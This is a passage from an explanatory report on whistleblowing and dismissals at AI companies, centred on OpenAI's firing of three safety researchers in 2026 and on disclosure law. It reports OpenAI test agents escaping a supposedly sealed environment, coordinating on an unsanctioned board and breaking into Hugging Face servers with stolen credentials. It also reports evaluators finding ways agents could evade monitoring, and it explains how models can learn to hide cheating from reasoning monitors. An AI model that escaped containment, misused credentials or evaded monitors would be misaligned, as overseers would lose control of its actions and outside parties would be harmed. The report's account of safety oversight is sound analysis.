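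Staff who remained at xAI could read Kim's complaint, which gives dates, quotations and the names of seven people he says he warned, including Musk and the head of legal. Nobody has accused Kim of going outside the company, so an employee who believed him could not count on internal channels, or even a direct warning to Musk, to prevent dismissal. That employee might take some comfort from Ba's departure, since Kim blames Ba far more than the company's other leaders. A sceptical colleague could reply that managers often end a project and dismiss the person running it, and that this was such a case.

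OpenAI's staff knew the outline of Beiermeister's case within about five weeks, but it was little more than a charge, a denial and an assurance from the company. The day after the story appeared, Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose job was to keep the company's work true to its founding purpose. Tech Brew treated the two events as part of one pattern, and some employees probably did too, although neither event is good evidence about what caused the other.

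An OpenAI employee who accepted the company's word would learn from the dismissal only that it had enforced its discrimination rules on a senior executive, and nothing about dissent. One who suspected a pretext would have no obvious way to adapt. Staff can stop sending documents to outsiders or decline to join a sit-in, but they can do little to prevent a false complaint about how they treat colleagues, except perhaps by making fewer enemies. Trying to do that would make a policy executive worse at the job, which can involve telling product teams that they cannot launch something.

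But less than three months after dismissing Beiermeister, OpenAI dropped the adult mode she had opposed, partly because other employees also had doubts about it. Staff could therefore conclude that criticism sometimes worked, at least when investors and advisers agreed with it, even if they were still unsure whether Beiermeister's criticism had contributed to her dismissal.

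## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, autumn 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the week of 28 September 2026. The company accused them of mishandling information, as it had accused Leopold Aschenbrenner two years earlier, and like him they replied that they had worked the way people at OpenAI normally did. This time, however, the company's investigators reportedly asked to see employees' personal phones, and one of the three had been the technical contact for outsiders examining one of OpenAI's worst security failures.

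### The three researchers

Each of the three researchers had worked on AI safety for years, partly at other organisations. They described their careers in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

Korbak wrote his doctorate on using reinforcement learning to make language models behave as people intend, then applied those techniques at Anthropic. At OpenAI he co-wrote the company's safety strategy and investigated why its Astra models had become harder to monitor. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, and he continued this kind of testing at OpenAI. He was one of the first people to notice models recognising when they were being tested.

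Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and later led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help run its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing", which became popular when 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in an environment it believed was sealed off. A swarm of them got out and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Chan reported that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

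METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate, published its findings in late August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's own account of the incident is dated 26 August on its *Security* page.

Outside investigators depend on company staff to tell them which records exist and what the logs mean. Korbak did much of this for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

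Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn about security, according to a New York Times report that The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The report appeared on 29 September, the same week as the dismissals.

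### Why the three wanted readable reasoning

Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a position paper called *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with co-authors from across the industry. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while it works through a problem, before it answers. A person, or more often a second model, can read that text and raise an alarm if, for example, an agent writes that it is going to look for someone else's password.

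This works because the text serves partly as the model's working memory. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a long problem it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text can be incomplete or misleading, but it often contains some of the information the model uses for its next step.

Developers can lose this advantage without meaning to. If they penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. They can also lose it by designing a model that passes long strings of numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next. The numbers can carry more information, which may improve performance, but nobody can read them. A company that gives up such a design for safety may fall behind rivals that use it, so the three wanted several companies to commit to the same limits.

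Their view was not unusual inside OpenAI. In their letter, they quoted Jakub, evidently chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as having said publicly that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". In its reply, OpenAI agreed that keeping advanced models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. The company therefore seems unlikely to have dismissed them simply for holding this view. More plausible causes are what they did to promote it and whom they talked to.

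### From the Astra article to OpenAI's reply

- 1 September 2026: The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI published its own post about Astra's capabilities and safeguards on the same day.
- 12 September: Sam Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
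- September: OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats. The Wall Street Journal reported this the following month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).
- 28 September to 1 October: OpenAI dismissed all three.
- 1 October: The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals, and OpenAI confirmed them.
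- 8 October: The three published their letter.
- 9 October: OpenAI replied in a public statement and an internal memo.

The day of the dismissals is uncertain. Free Press Journal gives it as 1 October, but the news broke that day, so the newspaper may have confused the two dates. On 8 October Korbak wrote that the dismissals had happened "last week", and OpenAI used the same words the next day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). That week began on Monday 28 September, and OpenAI had confirmed the dismissals by the afternoon of Thursday 1 October. They must therefore have happened within those four days, possibly in September.

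The three wrote that they had not told the media about their firing and would have preferred to avoid public attention. They complained of "the very public manner" of the firing, though the first public account came from a newspaper whose source isn't known.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI described the dismissals in broader terms in public than Korbak and Wang say it did to them. Its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), did not distinguish between the three cases.

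| Audience | Reason for the dismissals | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, orally | The way he communicated with METR | Forlini |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | Forlini |
| The press, 1 October | All three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" | CBS News |
| *Fortune*, by 9 October | A pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations | Forlini |
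| The public, 9 October | All three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" | CBS News |

These reasons are consistent, since reading an executive's email and telling an evaluator too much could both count as mishandling information. But OpenAI did not publicly identify an act, its date or the rule it broke. A colleague who heard only the public version could not have known that Wang's case involved an executive's email and Korbak's involved METR.

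### Korbak and METR

Forlini quoted Korbak's description of his last day. OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, then a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In the letter, he and his colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while he worked on it. They wrote that he had made "every effort" to follow the policies as they stood, and that METR needed close communication to trust the company.

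The contact for an outside investigation can still break the rules. He might send material that the agreement with the investigator does not cover, or use a private channel when the company has told him to use an official one. He might also tell the investigator which colleagues disagree with the company's account and what to ask them, which could be the most useful help he gives and also what annoys his employer most. OpenAI has not publicly accused Korbak of any of this.

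If Korbak's mistake was being too frank, anyone who replaced him would have to consider whether fully answering an evaluator's question might get them fired.

### Balesni's work with other companies

Balesni was helping to organise commitments among AI companies to keep their models monitorable, so he had to talk to people outside OpenAI, including some at its competitors. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to Free Press Journal, he also said his offence was "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations".

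Balesni has a stronger defence than Aschenbrenner, who did not claim that anyone had approved his edited document. If managers knew what Balesni was doing and let him continue, there should be emails or messages to prove it. But in their letter the three wrote of an "understanding" that senior people supported the work, not that anyone had approved particular materials. An executive can support an industry agreement without approving every document that someone sends to a rival.

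His work also raises a difficulty for the company. To agree on a limit to unreadable designs, companies have to describe what they would give up, and OpenAI's unreleased designs are some of its most valuable secrets. A description vague enough to protect those secrets might be too vague to base an agreement on. OpenAI could reasonably have wanted an executive or a lawyer to decide how much to reveal.

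### Wang and the executive's email

Wang gave the most detailed explanation. She said an executive had given her access to their mailbox to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own and didn't show which mailbox each one had come to. She accidentally opened a sensitive message, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

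OpenAI could check almost every part of her account. Mail systems commonly record who opened a message and when, the IT department should have her requests, and the executive would know whether she reported the mistake. If the records match her account and show that she opened a single message, dismissing her for it was remarkably harsh and would have taught her colleagues not to admit mistakes. If they show that she opened many messages over several weeks, her account would not be credible. OpenAI's reference to a pattern of violations suggests that it thinks she opened more than one message, but the company used that phrase about all three researchers.

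The reason OpenAI gave Wang for firing her, the email incident, had nothing to do with outside safety groups. Yet she warned colleagues that they could be fired for working closely with such groups, "without being told why". Her warning about these groups makes sense only if she thought the email incident was a pretext. OpenAI had told her why she was fired, so presumably she thought the explanation was false or incomplete.

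### The personal phones and the Signal messages

A different account of the investigation emerged in late October. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the three as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

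Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that when OpenAI checked the phones, it found that the three researchers' chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal were set to delete messages after a chosen time. Free Press Journal, summarising the Wall Street Journal, wrote only that "some of them" had been messaging an outside researcher, so it is not certain that all three had such chats.

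The disappearing-message setting is weak evidence of a leak. Many people use it for ordinary privacy, and in a chat between two people, either one can switch it on for both. Because the setting deletes messages, OpenAI could have learned that Korbak or Balesni talked to Greenblatt without learning whether they told him anything secret, unless some messages had survived or it had other evidence.

An employer could object to disappearing messages even if they contained no secrets. If researchers discuss their work in a chat that deletes itself, the company cannot check later what they disclosed, and it may breach a legal duty to keep records for a lawsuit or an official inquiry. The press has not reported whether OpenAI had a written rule against using such chats for work. If it did, the three may have broken it whatever they wrote. The deletion also hurt the researchers, because the missing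 messages might have cleared them.

According to Constantin, the three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. That can't be literally true of what Korbak told METR, since the investigation was meant to show METR things the public had not seen. Korbak presumably means that he shared nothing confidential without authorisation, so the dispute is still about what OpenAI had authorised.

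The three did not mention the phones or Greenblatt in their letter. They may have left them out on legal advice, or because they did not know that OpenAI considered the chats important, although they knew that the security team had asked to see them. Either way, a colleague who read the letter on 8 October and the reports about Signal two weeks later had reason to trust the letter a little less. OpenAI had already hinted at something of the kind on 9 October, when it said that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

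The phone checks took the company's investigation beyond its own systems. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said it had searched his digital records from his time there. A personal phone also holds messages to relatives, doctors and perhaps a lawyer or a journalist. California law generally stops employers from asking for employees' personal messages, except those an employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. Employees can refuse, but an at-will employee who does so in front of the security team may expect to lose the job anyway.

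### The search for a leak

The investigation reportedly began as a search for the source for the article about Astra. The three denied being the source and wrote that they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, since news that OpenAI was using a less readable design might encourage rivals to do the same, but it is weak evidence, because a researcher worried about the design might equally have hoped that publicity would stop it.

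OpenAI has not publicly accused the three researchers of being the source of the leak. If the investigators first suspected them of leaking and then accused them of something else, they may have come across other misconduct during a proper search for the leak, or they may have kept searching three critics until they found something.

Suppose a thorough search of files, email and phones would turn up a breach of some information rule by half of all employees. Investigators who searched three employees chosen at random would find breaches by all three only one time in eight. If the search would catch 90% of employees, they would find breaches by all three about 73% of the time. So when a company reports breaches by everyone it searched, staff can't tell from that result alone whether those people were more careless than their colleagues or almost anybody would have failed. In this case, staff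 would also have to consider that the three worked on related subjects and may have had similar habits.

OpenAI had an innocent reason to look at these people first. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, so he was bound to know some of what the article revealed. But he and his colleagues were also among those most worried by it. The people at an AI company who know most about a risk will often be the ones who object to it, so a fair leak investigation and a campaign against critics may start with the same people.

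### "Guessing where the line is"

In the letter's central argument, Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct OpenAI treated as normal one month became grounds for sudden dismissal the next, everyone there was left "guessing where the line is". This argument does not depend on proving that OpenAI retaliated, because a company could do this damage even if it sincerely believed the conduct was wrong.

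A rule guides people only if they can know beforehand what it forbids. Otherwise they have to guess. An employee who tells METR too much may lose a job and a large amount of equity, while one who tells it too little will probably suffer nothing, because METR may never learn what it missed. A sensible employee therefore avoids saying anything that might be forbidden, so the rule also prevents a lot of communication that the company permits.

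The argument fits Korbak best, because he was doing an assigned job for which, by his account, the policies did not yet fully exist. It fits Balesni fairly well if his managers knew about his outside conversations. It hardly fits Wang, whose defence is that she opened the email by accident, since nobody at OpenAI can have thought that reading an executive's private messages was normal. For the Signal chats, it depends on whether OpenAI had told staff not to use disappearing messages for work and had enforced this against others.

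OpenAI says the policies were clear and the procedures established. The two sides' accounts of the policies can't both be right, but this dispute should be easier to settle than one about motives, because OpenAI could produce the rule, the date it took effect and evidence that the three had seen it, and the three could point to colleagues who had done the same things openly. Neither side has published such records, although OpenAI could show its staff a policy without revealing anything private about the people it dismissed.

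If, as the researchers argue, the policies for an unprecedented investigation were changing from day to day, Korbak arguably had more reason than usual to ask before he shared anything. Rules for handling secrets often leave some decisions to staff judgement, because no list can cover every case. But employers that rely on judgement usually start with a warning when someone gets it wrong. OpenAI has not said whether it had warned any of the three.

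In the letter, the three made the modest request that OpenAI reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI could address much of the complaint with a page listing which evaluators employees may talk to, through which channels, and who can approve an exception. This would also make any later dismissal for breaking those rules easier to defend.

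### OpenAI's case

OpenAI had good reasons to be strict in September 2026. Someone had apparently given a reporter details of its newest model's design, which competitors could try to copy. According to Free Press Journal, the police had also recently arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. If the allegation is true, the company had just discovered that an employee with legitimate access was spying on its leaders. OpenAI would have been negligent not to investigate the leak to the reporter as well, and it could hardly have exempted the safety team.

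Safety researchers also need unusually wide access. They study models before release, read records of what went wrong and hear about designs the company may never announce. OpenAI can't check everything they tell outsiders, so it has to trust them. According to Chan, OpenAI wrote on 9 October that its work depended on "a high degree of trust". A manager who finds that an employee has been discussing work in disappearing messages may stop trusting them, even without proof that a secret got out.

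Even a well-meaning researcher who talks to several companies can let slip what one of them is doing, and Greenblatt had worked with Anthropic staff on a well-known 2024 study of its Claude models. An outsider's phone is also a target for hackers, and OpenAI can't protect it.

OpenAI denied that it had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg. It praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" and said it was deeply sad about the outcome. As in Beiermeister's case, such praise is easy to give and is weak evidence. Stronger evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it had appointed Korbak as METR's contact and that METR published a detailed report while he held the job. A company determined to hide its failures would have chosen a less forthcoming contact, or no evaluator at all.

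This case would justify an investigation, and possibly dismissals, but it doesn't establish that these three people did anything serious. OpenAI was looking for a culprit in September because of its security problems, which makes it more likely both that it found a real one and that it accused someone unfairly. Unless OpenAI discloses what the three shared and with whom, outsiders can reasonably conclude only that the investigation had a proper purpose and that the company has not shown the penalty was fair.

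### The letter from twenty House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They were concerned that he had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside AI safety group while OpenAI continued to suffer "a slew of cybersecurity incidents". They sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, Constantin reported.

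The members of Congress asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, which were much the same details that OpenAI's staff lacked. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and called on Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

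Any company would find it hard to make so broad a promise. "Safety information" could include the design of an unreleased model or instructions for getting around its safeguards, and a company has to be able to punish someone who gives those to the wrong person. A narrower promise, covering contact with named evaluators and public bodies, would protect the contacts that matter most for safety and still let OpenAI guard its designs.

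The rest of the Democrats' letter was about the break-in. The two employees who emailed executives had warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The Democrats complained that the company had not mentioned these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. They also noted that OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asked the company to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place.

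On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face break-in with its new monitoring system, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live attack because the developers know what to look for. Still, a 30-hour warning would have given staff ample time to shut the agents down. The result supports the view, held by the three researchers and the two employees who wrote to executives, that better monitoring was worth a delay.

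A letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a committee subpoena, has no legal force, so a company can answer it in general terms or not at all. The letter probably mattered more as a sign that dismissing safety staff now hurt a company politically, as Google had found when members of Congress wrote to Pichai about Gebru.

### Outside evaluators' access to OpenAI

Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. They asked the company to keep the promise Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with third-party safety assessors and would announce details within weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg.

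Later events were mostly reassuring about formal access. On 22 October METR published another report on OpenAI, about how the company monitors its own agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the monitoring system with deep access. They found several ways an agent could escape monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began. The report shows that METR could still publish criticism three weeks after the dismissals. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI continued to let evaluators in, because it describes the monitoring system as of 21 July, so the access may well have predated the dismissals.

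On 2 November OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which outside researchers from Cathedral Systems would work with OpenAI's teams and models (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*). This is better evidence of continued access, since OpenAI planned it after dismissing METR's former contact and while under pressure over the firings. But OpenAI chose the participants and the subject. Outsiders on a security project help the company fix its defences, whereas METR had also told the public how those defences failed.

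The letter calls for "high-trust, high-bandwidth" work with third parties, and much of that consists of informal help, such as an engineer mentioning that the interesting logs are in a different folder. Contracts can't easily guarantee such help, though they can guarantee an evaluator an account on the company's systems, a desk and the right to publish. If every answer has to pass through a lawyer, an evaluator may keep all its formal rights and still learn much less in the same three weeks.

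### What the remaining staff could infer

Staff who believed OpenAI's account could keep work conversations on company systems, turn off disappearing messages for anything related to the job, get written approval before sending material outside the company, and check whether they still had access to someone else's mailbox. These precautions would barely affect a typical engineer, but they would considerably slow the work of someone who depends on outsiders, such as a researcher negotiating with other companies about monitorability.

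Those who doubted the company could take the same precautions but had less reason to feel safe. Rumours added to the uncertainty. Colleagues had heard that, besides the public accusations, the case involved a shared memo at board level. The three called this a "mistaken assumption" and said nobody at OpenAI had ever put it to them. Forlini said people inside the company were still arguing about the firings more than a week later. When employees have to choose between rumours, some will believe the most alarming one and act on it.

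The lesson for staff became worse when the New York Times reported on the two employees' emails. The two had taken their concerns to the people in charge and not to outsiders, as companies usually ask internal critics to do. Executives told them that the release schedule came first, and the break-in followed. In one week, OpenAI's staff had some support for both beliefs that Morrison and Milliken blamed for organisational silence. Events suggested that speaking up inside the company changed nothing, as with the emails, and that talking to outsiders was dangerous, since the researchers had been dismissed.

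Some information still got out. On 3 November Reuters, citing five people familiar with the company, reported that OpenAI employees had also raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. People "familiar with the company" may have left long ago, so the report is weak evidence about the mood of current staff. But if OpenAI's crackdown made employees more afraid to talk to METR under their own names than to reporters anonymously, it would have protected the company's secrets less well than a clear rule about evaluators.

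## What staff may disclose: exit agreements, company policies and whistleblower law

The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. Employees currently have to infer this from contracts, a company policy on raising concerns, and statutes that mostly protect reports of lawbreaking. After a dispute in 2024 over what former employees could say, OpenAI published its policy and US senators drafted a whistleblower bill for the industry.

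### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the week Sutskever and Leike resigned, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. It forbade them ever to criticise the company or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which she wrote was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

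OpenAI sought silence from departing staff by putting at risk equity they had already earned, rather than by offering extra pay, as employers often do. Because its shares were not publicly traded, former staff also depended on the company for chances to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose it. He probably kept it, because a few weeks later OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel it, but he could not have known that when he refused.

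The secrecy also affected people who still worked at OpenAI. If a former colleague said nothing about the company's safety practices, current staff couldn't be sure whether that person had no complaints or had signed an agreement not to criticize the company, because anyone who had signed was forbidden to say so.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the provision should never have been in the exit papers and that he had not known about it. Piper then reported that his signature was on documents giving the company wide powers over employees' equity. He may not have read them closely, since chief executives sign many documents. But such a threat can work even if the company never carries it out, because the people who signed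 had no way of knowing that it wouldn't.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement agreements and had told current staff about the change. The exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the company might have left out some well-known safety researchers. This was hard to check because anyone still bound by an agreement could not say so.

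Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. That August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures to regulators. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish staff. Whether a report is protected depends on its content and who receives it.

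OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism but kept the duty of confidentiality. On the web page for its *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company wrote that it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and that current and former staff may not reveal those secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. A former researcher can therefore call OpenAI reckless but may be unable to give the details needed to persuade others.

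Other companies still use such terms. Many Google DeepMind staff in London had to accept them when they were hired. Meta obtained an order that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a critical memoir, from disparaging the company. A British member of Parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Meta says she signed her agreement voluntarily.

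### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* reports that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one had left Google DeepMind, and one worked at Google DeepMind after a period at Anthropic. Kokotajlo and William Saunders signed under their own names. The four signatories still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

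The signatories asked companies to commit to four things.

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks from AI, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to raise these concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former staff could discuss the risks openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
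- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it focused on "illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed some whistleblower protection but objected strongly to the fourth request. In his reply, which thezvi reproduced, he argued that disclosing a leading lab's confidential information could itself be dangerous, however good the motive. For example, a warning that a model can help make weapons might contain instructions for getting that help. He also thought the signatories wanted safety staff to be free to disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that product teams would respond by no longer inviting them to sensitive meetings.

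The second part of his argument is harder to answer, because safety staff depend on other people's candour and would lose some of it if any meeting might be reported in a newspaper. But the signatories had asked for less than Achiam suggested. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, if the company had one, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. The weak point in their proposal was that they did not say who would decide whether a process had failed, since an employee who loses an argument will often think it has.

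### What the companies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, which was three pages long. The latest published version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is dated 12 January 2026 and is 13 pages long. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called this version the most comprehensive in the industry. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports employees who raise concerns, and it campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

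| Company | What it has published | Who may report | To whom | Protection promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for it | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, an anonymous line, or any government body | No retaliation for reports in good faith |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | People working for Anthropic | Internal channels | Confidentiality and no retaliation |
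| Google DeepMind | No policy of its own; Google's Code of Conduct applies | Google staff | Channels listed in the Code | No retaliation |
| Meta | No full whistleblowing policy | Not fully public | Not fully public | Not fully public |
| xAI | Nothing | xAI employees | Not public | Not public |

In December 2025, Anthropic published its procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for testing dangerous abilities and guarding against them. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that the procedure covers only those breaches. The Google entry comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In a survey by the institute (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees. AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and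 xAI had still not published whistleblowing policies.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, also scored the policies. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three had similar overall scores only because their different weaknesses offset one another. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy easy to find and 3 for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic scored 0 for the first and 10 for the second. Both have published new policies since, so the scores are a poor guide to which company has the best policy now.

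OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of concern than the law does. Staff may report any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society, without showing that anyone broke a law. They may go to a regulator or Congress without telling the company first. The policy's definition of retaliation includes steps meant to discourage other people from speaking, so OpenAI has at least recognised in writing that punishing one person can silence others.

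OpenAI's process for handling safety concerns is weaker than the promise. When someone escalates a concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may refer the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. The process could therefore end with an employee learning that the proper executives had knowingly accepted a risk. AIWI found no right of appeal and no way to take a disagreement directly to the board's safety committee.

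The policy is also relevant to the three dismissals of autumn 2026, because its examples of misconduct include "using non-approved communication channels" and unauthorised disclosure to third parties. The researchers reportedly discussed work on Signal, so this gives some support to OpenAI's statement that it had clear rules. But the policy does not identify the approved channels or mention outside evaluators, even though OpenAI was about to depend on one. The "outside authorities" that staff may always contact are all public bodies.

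AIWI doubted that employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation where no statute backed it, because US employment contracts usually preserve the employer's right to dismiss people at will. It also cited research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that employees who keep a concern inside the company can still face retaliation, but not that reporting internally is riskier, since most people who report a problem tell their employer first.

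### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 is California's general whistleblower law. It covers employees in every industry but not contractors, whom AI companies often use to test their models.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They can be wrong if a reasonable person with the same information could have believed the same thing. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* reproduces the list of permitted recipients: a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over the employee, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, or a public body holding an inquiry. The protection applies whether or not reporting violations is part of the employee's job. The section also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes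 they may later disclose information to one of these recipients.

Newspapers and private organisations are not on the list. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, said in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that giving information to an outside safety group was "not protected by any law that I'm aware of". He thought it probably shouldn't be protected, but added that this did not make the dismissals right.

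The rules on proof favour the employee. The employee must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the report contributed to the dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the person regardless. The employee wins, because 60% is enough for the first test but well short of the second.

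These rules matter in disputes like Aschenbrenner's, where a company may have had two reasons for a dismissal. If the law had protected his security memo to directors, and a court believed his account of why OpenAI fired him instead of warning him again, he would have shown that the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have dismissed him over the planning document alone.

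### SB 53

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks.

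Which companies qualify is unclear, because most do not publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff that METR published the same week (Kodama and Chen, 2026), also treated Google and Anthropic as subject to the rules. Employees who know the size of their company's training runs may be able to work out whether it qualifies.

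SB 53 made it possible to report some dangers that break no law, but only for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps anyone in information security, but a court could read it more narrowly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the definition too narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had reduced the number of eligible people.

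A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Other staff can still report breaches of SB 53 under section 1102.5, because those breaches violate state law.

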